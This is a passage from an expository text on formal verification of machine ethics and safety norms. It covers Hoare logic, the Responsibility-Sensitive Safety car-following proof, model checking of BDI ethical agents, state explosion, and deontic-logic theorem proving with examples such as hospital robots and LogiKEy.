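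A Hoare triple can be true of a program that never finishes. Hoare's example program divides *x* by *y* through repeated subtraction. Its invariant is that *x* equals the remainder plus *y* times the quotient, and each pass through the loop preserves this. If *y* is zero, the loop runs forever, yet the triple is still true. Similarly, a dispenser that freezes before its first dose obeys the ban on consecutive doses. Lamport's paper introduced the terms "safety" for requirements that something bad never happens and "liveness" for requirements that something good eventually does. An invariant establishes safety, but a liveness norm such as "every request eventually leads to a dose" needs a further argument.

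### The safe distance between two cars

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), of the self-driving technology company Mobileye, applied this kind of reasoning to a legal norm in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), is meant to formalize the duty of care, which is the duty to act with reasonable care towards others. RSS requires a car never to cause a collision. It does not require the car to avoid every collision, because a car with others on all sides cannot stop them from driving into it.

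The first of its five rules is not to hit someone from behind. In the simplest scenario, two cars drive in the same direction in a single lane and neither reverses. The follower must keep a distance greater than

*d* = max(0, *v*ᵣ*ρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v*ᵣ + *aρ*)² / 2*b* − *v*_f² / 2*B*)

where

- *v*ᵣ and *v*_f are the speeds of the follower (the rear car) and the leader (the front car);
- *ρ* is the follower's reaction time;
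- *a* is the follower's greatest possible acceleration during that time;
- *b* is the least braking the follower applies afterwards;
- *B* is the hardest braking the leader ever applies, which is greater than *b*.

In one example, two cars travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with a reaction time of 1 s, *a* = 3 m/s², *b* = 4 m/s² and *B* = 8 m/s².

| Part of the formula | Meaning | Metres |
|---|---|---|
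| *v*ᵣ*ρ* | Follower's travel during the reaction time, at its current speed | 30 |
| ½*aρ*² | Extra travel because it accelerates | 1.5 |
| (*v*ᵣ + *aρ*)² / 2*b* | Follower's braking distance from 33 m/s | 136.125 |
| −*v*_f² / 2*B* | Leader's braking distance, subtracted | −56.25 |
| *d* | Minimum distance | 111.375 |

To prove the formula, we first find the worst case. At any moment, the follower is as far forward as possible if it has accelerated at *a* for the whole reaction time and then braked at only *b*. The leader is as far back as possible if it has braked at *B* from the beginning. If the cars don't collide in this case, they don't collide in any other.

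In the worst case, the gap may grow at first if the leader is faster. Once the speeds are equal, the leader becomes the slower car because it brakes harder, and the gap shrinks until both cars have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end. The cars start apart, so we only have to check the gap at the end. When both have stopped, the follower has travelled 167.625 m and the leader 56.25 m, and the difference is the 111.375 m in the table.

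Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, goes through the possible patterns of the two speeds and stresses that the argument depends on *b* being smaller than *B*. Otherwise, the formula can give too small a gap. Suppose a follower at 30 m/s brakes at 8 m/s² without delay, while a leader at 20 m/s brakes at 4 m/s². The follower needs 56.25 m to stop and the leader needs 50 m, so the formula requires a gap of only 6.25 m. But if they started 10 m apart, they would collide after about 1.4 seconds, while both were still moving.

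### The induction

RSS also defines a "proper response", which is what the follower must do when the gap becomes too small. During the reaction time *ρ*, the follower may accelerate at up to *a*. After that, it must brake at *b* or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. A stopped car must not start while the gap is unsafe.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a follower that obeys these rules never hits the leader from behind. They divide its journey into stretches, each of which starts with a safe gap:

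- The first stretch starts when the follower begins to drive, which it may do only if the gap is safe.
- While the gap remains safe there can be no collision, because the gap would have to become unsafe first.
- When the gap becomes unsafe, it has only just reached the minimum distance. The formula already allows for everything the follower may do next, so there is no collision before the gap is safe again or the follower has stopped.
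- A stopped follower stays where it is until the gap is safe.

Each stretch without a collision leads to another safe gap, from which the next one starts, and so the argument covers the whole journey.

Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, later proved the rule with a theorem prover, and their invariant makes the reason easier to see. Call the place where a car would come to rest if it braked now its stopping point, assuming braking at *b* for the follower and *B* for the leader. The invariant is that the follower is behind the leader and its stopping point is behind the leader's. With *x*ᵣ and *x*_f for the positions of the cars:

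*x*ᵣ ≤ *x*_f and *x*ᵣ + *v*ᵣ² / 2*b* ≤ *x*_f + *v*_f² / 2*B*

(The published formula has the follower's speed in both fractions, which is a misprint.)

When the follower brakes at *b*, its stopping point stays where it is, and harder braking pulls it back. The leader's stopping point never moves back, because the leader never brakes harder than *B*. The follower can therefore violate the invariant only before it starts to brake. With both at 30 m/s, the follower stops in 112.5 m and the leader in 56.25 m, so the invariant requires a gap of 56.25 m. During one second of reaction time, the follower can push its stopping point forward by at most 55.125 m. Adding this to the required gap gives 111.375 m.

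### What one argument covers

This proof covers every combination of speeds, every pattern of braking within the limits and journeys of any length. As Strauss and Mitsch emphasize, it also covers every controller that keeps to the limits, because it allows any acceleration within them. They also proved that the distance is the smallest that works, since a follower that starts any closer will collide in the worst case.

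Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues compare this with a statistical approach. They assume that society would want self-driving cars to cause at most one fatality per billion hours of driving, a thousandth of the rate for human drivers. Collecting enough evidence that cars meet this target would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and any change to the planning software would mean starting again.

The proof holds only within its scenario, however. If the leader brakes harder than *B*, the induction fails. Hasuo explicitly excludes the case where a comet hits the leader and stops it instantly. Cars that cut in, cross at a junction or approach head-on each need their own rule and proof.

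### Is the burden too great for capable agents?

Jilk doesn't rule out hand proof, and he notes that an agent that never acts is easy to verify. But he expects hand proof to be very burdensome for general artificial intelligence, for three main reasons. Developers would have to repeat the proof after every change to the code. If the agent learns, the proof must cover every history of inputs it might learn from. And the specification would keep changing, whereas a microprocessor's is generally stable once detailed design begins, because people have built microprocessors before.

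The first reason is too strong as Jilk states it, because a change matters only if it affects something the proof relied on. Hoare had already observed that one can replace any part of a program with another that meets the same criterion of correctness. Loos, Platzer and Nistor (2011) used this principle in *Adaptive Cruise Control* to build a proof about motorway traffic. They started with two cars in one lane, using a safe-distance condition that is algebraically the same as the later RSS formula. They extended the result to any number of cars in a lane, then to cars entering and leaving it, and then to any number of lanes. A manufacturer could substitute a different cruise controller and would need a new proof only for the two-car case.

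Such modules are not guaranteed to work together. Loos and colleagues describe a rule for changing lanes that looks safe for any single merge but can fail when two happen at once. Under the rule, the car ahead of the gap speeds up and the car behind it slows down. If two cars merge at the same time, one in front of and one behind the same car, that car is asked to speed up and slow down at once, which it cannot do.

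Dividing a manoeuvre into stages also helps. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) describes an extension of Hoare's logic to moving vehicles, in which the condition at the end of one stage is the starting condition of the next. An ordinary Hoare triple would permit a collision during a stage, so this logic adds a fourth component, a condition that must be true throughout the stage.

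Some changes do invalidate the invariant, which makes Jilk's objection stronger. Wang (2026), in *AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs*, reports such a case from a verified garbage collector, a program that frees memory no longer in use. The collector could clear recent objects without scanning older ones, and its proof relied on the invariant that no older object pointed to a newer one. That invariant held as long as programs could not modify existing objects.

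When the developers decided to allow modifications, the invariant became false. They changed the collector to keep a record of pointers from older to newer objects, and the new invariant was that every such pointer was in the record. This affected several layers of the proof but not its final conclusion about the collector. A later audit found that the old assumption was still in part of the specification, where it excluded the behaviour the developers had wanted to add.

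Whether Jilk's second reason, learning, applies depends on what the norm is about. As Lamport points out, a machine's next step depends on its current state, so a proof need not consider how the machine got there. Learning makes the state much larger, but the invariant may not have to mention what the agent has learned. Suppose the dispenser uses a trained model to predict when the patient needs the drug, instead of waiting for requests. The proof relied only on the lock, so it remains valid whatever the model has learned. Similarly, the safe-distance proof does not depend on how a car plans its journey.

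This doesn't work for every norm. If the dispenser must never give a dose to a sleeping patient, and a trained network classifies the patient as asleep or awake from camera images, then the proof has to cover the network's classifications. Jilk's objection applies fully to such norms.

Jilk proposes keeping learning out of the proof by putting a runtime norm checker between the agent and the world. The checker would examine each proposed action and allow it only if it conformed to the norm. Developers could verify the checker by hand once and leave it in place while the rest of the agent changed. He notes that each project would probably need its own checker, and that new sensors or actuators would require changes to the norm.

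The specification may keep changing, but Jilk acknowledges that behavioural norms are only part of what developers specify. A car's navigation, comfort settings and planning may change every week while the ban on rear-end collisions stays the same. Some changes to the norm itself also need no new proof, because the safe-distance proof uses variables for its limits, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose the values. If a regulator raised the assumed maximum braking of the car in front from 8 to 10 m/s², the minimum distance in the example would rise from about 111 m to about 123 m.

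Changing the structure of a rule takes more work. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider a small addition to RSS that would require a car to accelerate slightly when another approaches fast from behind. Because the same car might also have to brake for the one in front, the proof could no longer treat cars in pairs and would need a different technique.

Jilk's estimate assumed no "breakthrough innovation" in methods for proving theorems about software. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) still describes proof development for seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, as largely human work, with new obligations arising as the kernel evolves. But AI is starting to take over some proof maintenance. In Wang's project, OpenAI's Codex proposed the new invariant and helped repair the proof, while Wang judged whether the invariant expressed the right requirement. Wang did not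 measure how much time this saved. *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (2026) goes further with ACDC, a system that repairs faults in a compiler and automatically updates the correctness proofs affected by the repairs.

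## How does a model checker prove conformance by exploring every run?

A hand proof usually needs an invariant, and somebody has to think of it. A model checker avoids that step by listing every state the agent can reach:

1. Put the initial state on a list.
2. Take a state from the list that has not been explored yet. Work out the agent's next action and every state that could follow, one for each possible input.
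3. If a step breaks the norm, stop and return the run that led to it.
4. Otherwise, add any new states to the list and go back to step 2. When no unexplored states remain, the norm holds.

For the pill dispenser, a state consists of the last action and the last input.

| State | Next action | States that can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Start | wait | (wait, request) or (wait, quiet) |
| (wait, request) | dose | (dose, request) or (dose, quiet) |
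| (wait, quiet) | wait | (wait, request) or (wait, quiet) |
| (dose, request) | wait | (wait, request) or (wait, quiet) |
| (dose, quiet) | wait | (wait, request) or (wait, quiet) |

No dose follows another, and every step leads to a state already in the table, so the search stops and the norm holds.

If a programmer forgets the condition that the last action must not be a dose, the dispenser will give a second dose in the state (dose, request). The checker would then return a run with two requests followed by two consecutive doses. The developer can see from this counterexample how the fault arises, whereas a failed attempt at a hand proof may not even show that a fault exists.

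The finished list of states is an invariant because it contains the initial state and no step leads out of it. For the dispenser with an electronic lock, the list would contain no state in which the last action was a dose and the lock is open, which is the clause the engineer had to find by hand.

Norms that require something to happen eventually need a different search, because no finite part of a run can break them. If a model with finitely many states has a run that breaks such a norm, it also has one that ends in a loop, so the checker looks for a loop in which the required event never happens. The norm "every request eventually leads to a dose" fails in this way, because the dispenser can miss a second request and then wait forever. (To check it, the program must add to each state whether a request is still unanswered.)

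### Running the agent's own program

*Machines That Know Right And Cannot Do Wrong* (Dennis and Slavkovik, 2018) describes the most common way of verifying ethical reasoning in machines. Developers put the ethical decisions in a separate agent, and a model checker examines what that agent decides for every combination of incoming information.

Developers often write such agents in a belief-desire-intention (BDI) language. Beliefs are the information, which may be wrong, that the agent has about its surroundings. Desires are its long-term goals, and intentions are the goals it is currently pursuing. In each cycle, the agent updates its beliefs, selects a rule that fits its beliefs and goals, and carries it out. One rule for the dispenser might be "if you believe the patient has asked, and you do not believe you have just given a dose, give a dose".

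In 2011, Webster, Fisher and colleagues checked control systems for an uncrewed aircraft against part of the Rules of the Air, which pilots must follow. They first described a basic system in the input language of the SPIN model checker. They then programmed a more advanced one in the BDI language Gwendolen and checked it with Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF).

AJPF runs the agent's actual program, so nobody has to write a separate model of it that could contain mistakes. It uses a modified Java virtual machine. When the agent asks for new information, AJPF supplies one possible set of beliefs and lets the program continue. Once the run ends or reaches a state that AJPF has already examined, AJPF goes back to the last point where it supplied beliefs and supplies a different set.

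*Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning* (Dennis, 2021) describes a small example agent with two rules, "if you believe there is an obstacle, stop" and "if you believe there is a path, follow it". The sensors may produce endlessly varied data, but the agent receives only the beliefs "obstacle" and "path". AJPF therefore has four combinations of beliefs to try, and can establish that the agent tries to stop whenever it believes there is an obstacle. This does not establish that the belief is true or that the brakes work.

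### An aircraft that ranks its options

*Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) extended Gwendolen for an uncrewed aircraft in an emergency. In normal flight, the aircraft follows plans that comply with the Rules of the Air. If none of them works, it gets new ones from a separate planner, which lists the ethical concerns that each plan would violate. The agent compares plans by their most serious violations and, if two plans tie, by their next most serious.

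In one scenario, the aircraft is low on fuel and has three places to land. The numbers show how serious each violation is:

| Landing site | Concerns violated |
|---|---|
| Field with power lines | Critical infrastructure (4), objects on the ground (3), low-flying rule (2), own aircraft (1) |
| Field with people | People (5), low-flying rule (2) |
| Empty public road | Critical infrastructure (4), low-flying rule (2) |

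The agent rejects the field with people because of the 5. The other two sites both have a 4, but the field with power lines also has a 3, so the aircraft lands on the road.

The paper's formal check used another scenario. An unknown aircraft approaches head-on, and turning right, as the rules require, does not help. The planner offers a left turn, an emergency landing or a return to base. AJPF let the intruder appear or disappear at any point, and so explored every order in which the agent might try these plans. It proved that whenever the chosen plan violated a concern, every untried plan violated one at least as serious. Checking each property took between 21 and 25 seconds, and the model had only 54 states.

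Dennis, Fisher, Slavkovik and Webster published a fuller study in 2016. Dennis describes the three ways in which they varied the agent's situation:

- They gave it unnamed plans with every combination of violated concerns, and checked that it chose the least unethical.
- They fixed the plans and their consequences but varied which ones were available. This was the check that the aircraft would land on a road only if the empty field was unavailable.
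- They fixed the available plans but varied which ones succeeded, as with the intruder.

The first and third of these checks take the ranking as given, so they cannot detect an error in it, such as one in the 2013 paper. In another scenario, the aircraft's brakes fail as it lines up for take-off. It can turn left into the runway lights, turn right towards a member of staff, or continue towards a manned aircraft. The text ranks hitting the manned aircraft as most serious and damaging the uncrewed one as least serious, so the agent turns left. But the printed program lists the numbers in the opposite order. With those numbers, the agent would continue towards the manned aircraft, and a checker using the same ranking would confirm that it had chosen the least serious violation.

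The second check can expose such an error, because someone has decided in advance where the aircraft should land.

### A robot that protects people from a hole

In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) studied a robot that could stop people from falling into a hole. Winfield and others had already tested the idea with small physical robots, some of which stood in for people. For the formal check, the researchers rebuilt the system in Java on a 5 by 5 grid, because AJPF needed a finite number of states. The hole was in the centre, and the robot and two people started along one side. In each step, the robot could move to any square, and each person had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

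AJPF proved that the robot always reached its destination but could not prove that nobody fell into the hole, because in some runs the hole lay between the robot and the person in danger. The researchers therefore proved a weaker norm: if the robot has a safe path to a person whenever that person is in danger, the person does not fall in.

Read literally, the printed formula for this norm applies only to runs in which the person is in danger at every moment. No such run exists because the robot cannot detect danger until somebody has moved, so the formula would be true however the robot behaved. This may be just a misprint, but a checker that reports "holds" when an agent obeys a norm also does so when no agent could break the formula. Developers should therefore also check that the situation the norm describes can occur.

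Dennis and colleagues also checked the robot's decision component without the grid. The component had to choose among four unnamed actions, each of which could lead to any combination of four bad outcomes, or none: a person in the hole, the robot in the hole, a person in a collision or the robot in a collision. That gives 2¹⁶, or 65,536, combinations. AJPF proved that if the component selected an action that would leave a person in the hole, every other action would too.

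The component treated any harm to a person as worse than any harm to the robot, so it would let the robot be destroyed rather than come slightly too close to someone. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that coming slightly too close to save the robot may be acceptable, but their language for ranking outcomes could not express that choice.

### Adding probabilities

When a norm fails in some runs, developers may want to know how often. A probabilistic model checker gives each step a probability and calculates the chance that a run will reach a bad state. The chance from any state is the average of the chances from the possible next states, weighted by how likely each one is. This gives a set of equations, which the program solves for all states together. It can then check a norm such as "the chance that someone falls in is below 1%".

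Dennis and colleagues exported their grid model to PRISM, a checker of this kind. PRISM calculated that the first person never fell into the hole and that the second fell in with probability 0.71875. The robot always went to the far corner on its first move, because that was the safe square closest to its goal, and this left the second person on the other side of the hole.

The physical robots had performed quite differently:

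| Result | Grid model | Physical robots |
|---|---|---|
| At least one person safe | 100% | About 58% |
| Both people safe | About 28% | 9% |

The main reason is that the model was much cruder than the experiment. For example, the robot in the model could cross the whole grid in one step. PRISM's figures are exact for the model, but they would have been a poor guide to the real system's safety.

### Asimov's laws with two tasks and with three

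*On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* (Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) describes the controller that ranks tasks by Asimov's laws. The controller simulates each candidate task and compares the results in pairs, first by how close the person would come to danger, then by how close the robot would get to the place the person told it to go, and then by how close the robot would come to danger. If two tasks tie on all three, it uses the robot's walking distance or waiting time to decide.

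For each law and each pair of tasks, AJPF tried all three possible results: the first task is better, the second is better, or neither is. The researchers checked one property for each law. For example, they checked whether the robot disobeys an order only to keep the person safer.

| Candidate tasks | Comparisons allowed | States | Time per property |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | All | 1,192 | 43 to 52 seconds |
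| 3 | All | Not known | Stopped after a week |
| 3 | Only consistent ones | 1,708,076 | 64 to 76 hours |

AJPF tried some combinations of comparisons that were impossible in practice, such as task 1 being better than task 2, task 2 better than task 3, and task 3 better than task 1. With no best task, the controller selected nothing, so AJPF quickly found a counterexample to the property that the controller eventually selects a task. The researchers then excluded circular comparisons and justified this with informal proofs based on simple assumptions about objects in space. All the properties then held, but adding the third task had still multiplied the number of states by more than 1,400.

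The controller was written in Python, so AJPF could not run it directly. Instead, a program translated its decision rules into a Java model. Bremner and colleagues acknowledge that this approach was as demanding as checking a running program but did not check the code that the robot used.

The proof also left out the controller's safety thresholds, because the model checker received only the results of comparisons. The controller treats two tasks as equally safe if both keep the person beyond a set distance from danger. This distance was 1.5 metres in most of the experiments and 1 metre in another, but the proof would be equally valid if it were 1.5 centimetres.

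### How quickly the cases multiply

One extra task makes such a difference because it adds many possible rankings. A law that allows ties can rank three tasks in 13 ways: six without ties, six with exactly two tasks tied, and one with all three tied. Three laws can rank the tasks independently, so there are 13³, or 2,197, cases.

| Tasks | Rankings under one law | Cases under three laws |
|---|---|---|
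| 2 | 3 | 27 |
| 3 | 13 | 2,197 |
| 4 | 75 | 421,875 |
| 5 | 541 | 158,340,421 |
| 10 | 102,247,563 | About 10²⁴ |

These are only the possible inputs, and AJPF's state counts also include the steps of the controller's reasoning. At a million cases per second, a program would need about 34 billion years to check the cases for ten tasks. This growth is called the state explosion problem, and there are several ways to reduce it.

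One is abstraction, replacing the system with a simpler one that keeps only what matters for the norm. The Asimov controller selects a task only if it is preferable to every other candidate, so we can prove that the selected task never ranks below a rival by considering just that task and one rival. Each of the three laws has three possible results for this pair, which gives 27 cases however many candidates there are. But a person has to justify this shortcut. It also doesn't prove that the controller always selects something, because that depends on all the comparisons being consistent.

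An abstraction is safe for proving that a norm always holds if it includes everything the real system can do. If it also includes things the system can't do, the checker may report false alarms, as it did with the circular comparisons.

Symbolic model checking keeps all the states but describes them with formulas instead of listing them. A system with 100 yes-or-no variables has about 10³⁰ states, but the short formula "the lock is closed" describes half of them. The program computes a formula for the states the system can reach in one step, then in two, and continues until it finds no new states.

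Another symbolic method uses a SAT solver, a program that searches for a way to make a formula true by setting its variables to "yes" or "no". Four variables can record a task's position in a ranking of ten, so 120 variables can describe how three laws rank ten tasks. The solver looks for rankings in which the controller selects one task although another is better. If it proves that none exist, the norm holds in all 10²⁴ cases. The solver can often rule out huge numbers of cases at once, but this isn't guaranteed, and for some systems the formulas become too large to handle.

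### Keeping the verified agent small

Developers can also limit the number of states by giving the verified agent less to do. In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) did this with a four-wheeled robot for inspecting nuclear sites. Ordinary navigation software, which they did not verify, plans the route and drives the robot. A separate BDI agent monitors the distance sensor, and its only norm is that the robot must stop immediately when it detects an obstacle within 5 cm.

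The researchers wrote this requirement in structured English, and a tool translated it into temporal logic. They used AJPF to check the agent's decisions and Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, to check the code that connects the agent to the robot. They then tested the whole system in simulation and in the laboratory. The proofs don't cover the processing of sensor data or the software that carries messages between components.

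This agent closely resembles Jilk's runtime norm checker. Benjumea and colleagues recommend the design for structured environments with well-defined hazards, where a simple response such as stopping brings the robot to a safe state. An aircraft in flight has no equally simple option, so its agent has to compare plans.

*Safe-ROS* checks the agent before the robot starts work. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) recommends the same approach for a robot's high-level decisions and notes that checking in advance doesn't slow the agent down while it runs.

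## How does a theorem prover derive conformance from axioms?

An automated theorem prover starts from axioms, some describing the agent and its surroundings and others stating the norms, and searches for a chain of logical steps from them to the desired conclusion. Because an axiom can begin with "for every cycle" or "for every patient", one proof can cover infinitely many cases. A model checker, by contrast, needs a system whose states it can list, or at least describe compactly.

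### Proof by refutation

Many provers assume the opposite of the statement to be proved and look for a contradiction. Four lines of input are enough for the pill dispenser with the electronic lock. Closed(*k*) means the lock is closed at the start of cycle *k*.

1. Dose(*k*) → Closed(*k*+1), for every cycle *k*. A dose leaves the lock closed for the next cycle.
2. Dose(*k*) → ¬Closed(*k*), for every cycle *k*. The dispenser gives a dose only if the lock is open.
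3. Dose(*c*).
4. Dose(*c*+1).

Lines 1 and 2 describe the dispenser. Lines 3 and 4 negate the norm by assuming that the dispenser gives doses in some cycle *c* and in the next. Substituting *c* for *k* in line 1 and using line 3 gives Closed(*c*+1). Substituting *c*+1 for *k* in line 2 and using line 4 gives ¬Closed(*c*+1). These contradict each other, so the dispenser never gives doses in two consecutive cycles.

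The prover finds the right substitutions by matching formulas. It also tries steps that do not contribute to the proof, such as combining lines 1 and 4 to get Closed(*c*+2). Thousands of axioms allow a great many useless steps, and a prover's speed depends largely on how well it chooses which steps to try first.

Bringsjord and colleagues consider the usual kind of refutation proof impenetrable to nearly everyone except specialists. They wanted human overseers to follow a robot's reasoning, so they chose natural deduction, a style of proof that makes suppositions and later discharges them, much as mathematicians do.

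### When the search does not stop

The dispenser's axioms are written in first-order logic, where statements can be about all or some of the things in a domain. Given enough time and memory, a well-designed prover will find a proof of any conclusion that follows from first-order axioms, but it may run forever if the conclusion doesn't follow.

Suppose a faulty dispenser waits in cycle 1, and whenever it waits in one cycle it also waits in the next. A developer who doesn't notice the fault tries to prove that the dispenser will eventually give a dose. The prover assumes that the dispenser never gives one and looks for a contradiction. A simple prover then derives that the dispenser waits in cycles 2, 3, 4 and so on, without ever finding one. A better prover might recognise that no proof exists in this case, but no prover can do so in every such case, which is why logicians call first-order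 logic semi-decidable.

Mermet and Simon (2016), in *Formal Verification of Ethical Properties in Multiagent Systems*, point out that when a prover fails to show that an agent obeys a rule, no program can always determine whether the agent breaks the rule or the prover has not found the proof.

Developers are more likely to get an answer if they also run a model finder such as Nitpick, which looks for a counterexample. For the faulty dispenser, a counterexample would be a run in which it always waits. But model finders usually search only finite situations, so if every counterexample is infinite, both the prover and the model finder may fail to give an answer.

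An agent that relies on a prover while it works needs a rule for such cases. Bringsjord and colleagues would have the robot pause and consult a team of human overseers, but in a hospital that delay could cause harm.

### Testing the norms before using them

A refutation prover stops as soon as it finds a contradiction, even if the contradiction follows from the axioms without the denied conclusion. If the norms contradict each other, as those about Chisholm's surgeon do in standard deontic logic, the prover can therefore "prove" that any agent conforms.

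The remedy is to check that the norms are consistent before trying to prove anything from them. The developer can look for a model of the norms, which would show that they are consistent. The developer can also run the prover on the axioms alone, without a negated conclusion. If it finds a contradiction, the norms are inconsistent. If neither search succeeds in the time available, it remains unknown whether the norms are consistent.

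Even expert logicians can overlook an inconsistency. Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre recall in *A Deontic Logic Reasoning Infrastructure* that the prover LEO-II found a previously unnoticed inconsistency in Kurt Gödel's argument for the existence of God. A slightly different version by the logician Dana Scott is consistent.

### Two robots in intensive care

In 2006, Bringsjord and colleagues illustrated their approach with an imagined hospital in 2020. Robot R1 looks after a patient who is on life support but expected to recover. Robot R2 looks after a patient in extreme pain who needs a very expensive drug. R1 could end the life support to obtain organs for five people on waiting lists, and R2 could delay the drug to save the hospital money.

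They ranked the four possible outcomes:

- Neither robot does harm: +!!, the best outcome.
- R2 delays the drug, but R1 maintains life support: −.
- R1 ends life support, but R2 delivers the drug: −!.
- Both do harm: −!!, the worst outcome.

The hospital's overseers can choose from four ethical codes, called J, J*, O and O*. (Here O names a code, not the obligation operator.) For each code, Bringsjord and colleagues asked whether the best outcome was provable. The fourth column shows which outcomes remain possible if each robot does what its code requires.

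| Code | R1 ought to | R2 ought to | Possible outcomes | Is +!! provable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | End life support | No rule | −! or −!! | No |
| J* | End life support | Delay the drug | −!! | No |
| O | No rule | Deliver the drug on time | −! or +!! | No |
| O* | Maintain life support | Deliver the drug on time | +!! | Yes |

Only code O* guarantees the best result. Bringsjord and colleagues conclude that this result can be obtained only under O*, but R1 might still leave the life support alone under code O.

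They also explain how to repeat the derivation with an ordinary first-order prover, which has no "ought" operator, by treating a whole deontic statement as an object. The formula T(o(r1, n(term))) then means that "R1 ought to see to it that life support is not terminated" is a theorem.

### From "ought" to "does"

Code O* only states what the robots ought to do, whereas the ranking of outcomes depends on what they actually do. Bringsjord and colleagues connect the two with an extra premise:

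If a robot ought to see to it that it ought to see to it that *p*, then it sees to it that *p*.

Bringsjord and colleagues call this kind of doubled obligation "stringent" and assume that the robots always fulfil stringent obligations. The codes contain only single obligations, so somebody must establish that these are stringent. They leave that to human overseers using an interactive reasoning system. Once the obligations are accepted as stringent, R1 maintains life support, R2 delivers the drug, and the best outcome follows in a few steps.

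The hospital proof depends mostly on the premise that the robots are obedient. Lines 1 and 2 in the dispenser example describe how the device works, and an engineer could check them against its program. Nothing in the hospital example describes R1's program, so the proof would still be valid if R1 had a serious bug. The proof shows which code to choose if the robots are obedient, which may be useful to the overseers, but it does not show that they are obedient.

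Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg (2015), in *Automated Reasoning for Robot Ethics*, repeated the example in standard deontic logic without this premise. In that logic, something is obligatory if it is true in every ideal world, meaning every possible situation that fulfills all the norms. They gave the theorem prover Hyper the codes and the ranking of outcomes, stated that code O* was in force, and added that in some ideal world the outcome was not the best one.

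In every ideal world, O* requires R1 to maintain life support and R2 to deliver the drug. Furbach and colleagues had specified that the ranking also applies in ideal worlds, so the outcome there must be the best one, which contradicts the assumption that it is not. Hyper found the contradiction in 2.596 seconds, and another reasoner, Pellet, found it in 2.548. Both programs would also have stopped if there had been no contradiction, because the translated problem belongs to a decidable part of first-order logic.

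This version doesn't need to assume obedience because it covers only the ideal worlds. It establishes that under code O* the best outcome *ought* to come about. Furbach and colleagues describe this as proving that the code guarantees the outcome, but if a robot disobeys, the actual world is not ideal and the result doesn't apply to it.

### LogiKEy: many deontic logics in one prover

Writing a separate prover for every deontic logic would take a lot of work. *Designing Normative Theories of Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, 2019) presents LogiKEy, a framework that avoids that work by defining each logic inside higher-order logic. Higher-order logic extends first-order logic with statements about properties and functions, and Isabelle and several automated provers already support it.

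In LogiKEy, a deontic formula φ becomes a property that each possible world either has or lacks. *R*(*w*, *v*) means that world *v* is ideal from the standpoint of world *w*. Standard deontic logic then needs only one definition for its operator:

O(φ) is true in *w* if and only if, for every world *v*, *R*(*w*, *v*) → φ(*v*).

It also needs an axiom that every world has at least one ideal world. Without this axiom, a world could have no ideal worlds, and every φ would then be trivially true in all of them and so obligatory. With it, a prover can derive A3, the rule that nothing is both obligatory and forbidden, since no ideal world can satisfy both *p* and ¬*p*.

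A logic that can handle broken duties needs a different definition. For system E, a dyadic logic by Lennart Åqvist, LogiKEy replaces *R* with a relation that compares how good two worlds are. O(ψ / φ) is true if ψ holds in the best worlds where φ holds, as in Hansson's and Lewis's interpretation. The embedding takes about 30 lines of Isabelle code.

LogiKEy has three layers. The first contains the logics, the second contains ethical or legal theories written in those logics, and the third contains applications, such as a smart home that checks whether it is processing personal data lawfully. Difficulties in a higher layer may force the designer to change a lower one, as a test with European data protection law shows. The encoding contained three norms and one fact:

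1. Personal data ought to be processed lawfully.
2. If someone has processed the data unlawfully, the data ought to be erased.
3. If the processing was lawful, the data ought to be kept, for example because of a contract with the customer.
4. Someone has processed Peter's data unlawfully.

In standard deontic logic, this encoding failed in the same way as Lawniczak's encoding of Article 16. Nitpick found no model, and the provers derived a duty to erase Peter's data, a duty to keep them and a duty to kill Mary. Each proof listed the axioms it used, so a designer could trace the conflict to norm 2, which produced the duty to erase, and norms 1 and 3, which produced the duty to keep.

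Benzmüller and colleagues then wrote the norms as conditional obligations in system E. Nitpick now found a model of the norms, which shows that they are consistent, and a counterexample showing that the duty to kill Mary does not follow from them. The provers found no contradiction before they ran out of time, but that alone would not have proved consistency.

For system E, asking whether a prover can derive a duty to kill Mary is a better test than checking consistency. The embedding does not require that there is always a best world. If a designer wrote both "*p* is obligatory" and "¬*p* is obligatory", Nitpick could make both true with a model that has no best world, and the norms would pass the consistency check. But in every model that satisfies both, all unconditional obligations are vacuously true, so a prover could derive the duty to kill Mary. Designers should therefore check whether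 an absurd conclusion follows as well as whether a model exists.

*A Deontic Logic Reasoning Infrastructure* uses another formalism, input/output logic, to derive what to do with Peter's data, which none of the queries in system E covered. Input/output logic stores each norm as a pair of a condition and a duty and determines which duties the facts trigger. Two automated provers derived the duty to erase the data within milliseconds, and Nitpick found counterexamples to the two conclusions that should not follow. However, this embedding was an approximation that could combine only a limited number of facts.

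All these results depend on the embedding being faithful, meaning that a formula is valid in the original logic exactly when its translation is valid in higher-order logic. Benzmüller and colleagues proved this by hand for system E. They also recommend testing each embedding on known problems, since a hand proof doesn't rule out mistakes in the code.

LogiKEy can also check longer ethical arguments. The philosopher Alan Gewirth argued that anyone who acts for a purpose must accept that all such agents have a right to freedom and well-being. David Fuenmayor and Christoph Benzmüller formalized this argument in Isabelle, matching each main step to a step in Gewirth's text and leaving the details in between to automated provers. The provers helped them find and repair some minor problems. The conclusion depends on the axioms they added, such as the axiom that freedom and well-being are necessary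 for every purpose, and a critic of Gewirth could reject one of them.

Benzmüller and colleagues propose an ethical reasoner that would check norms at runtime, like the checker Jilk describes, but they left building one for real machines to future work. The reasoner would only judge proposed actions, so someone would still have to show that the machine cannot act without its approval.

### Proof obligations from the agent's design

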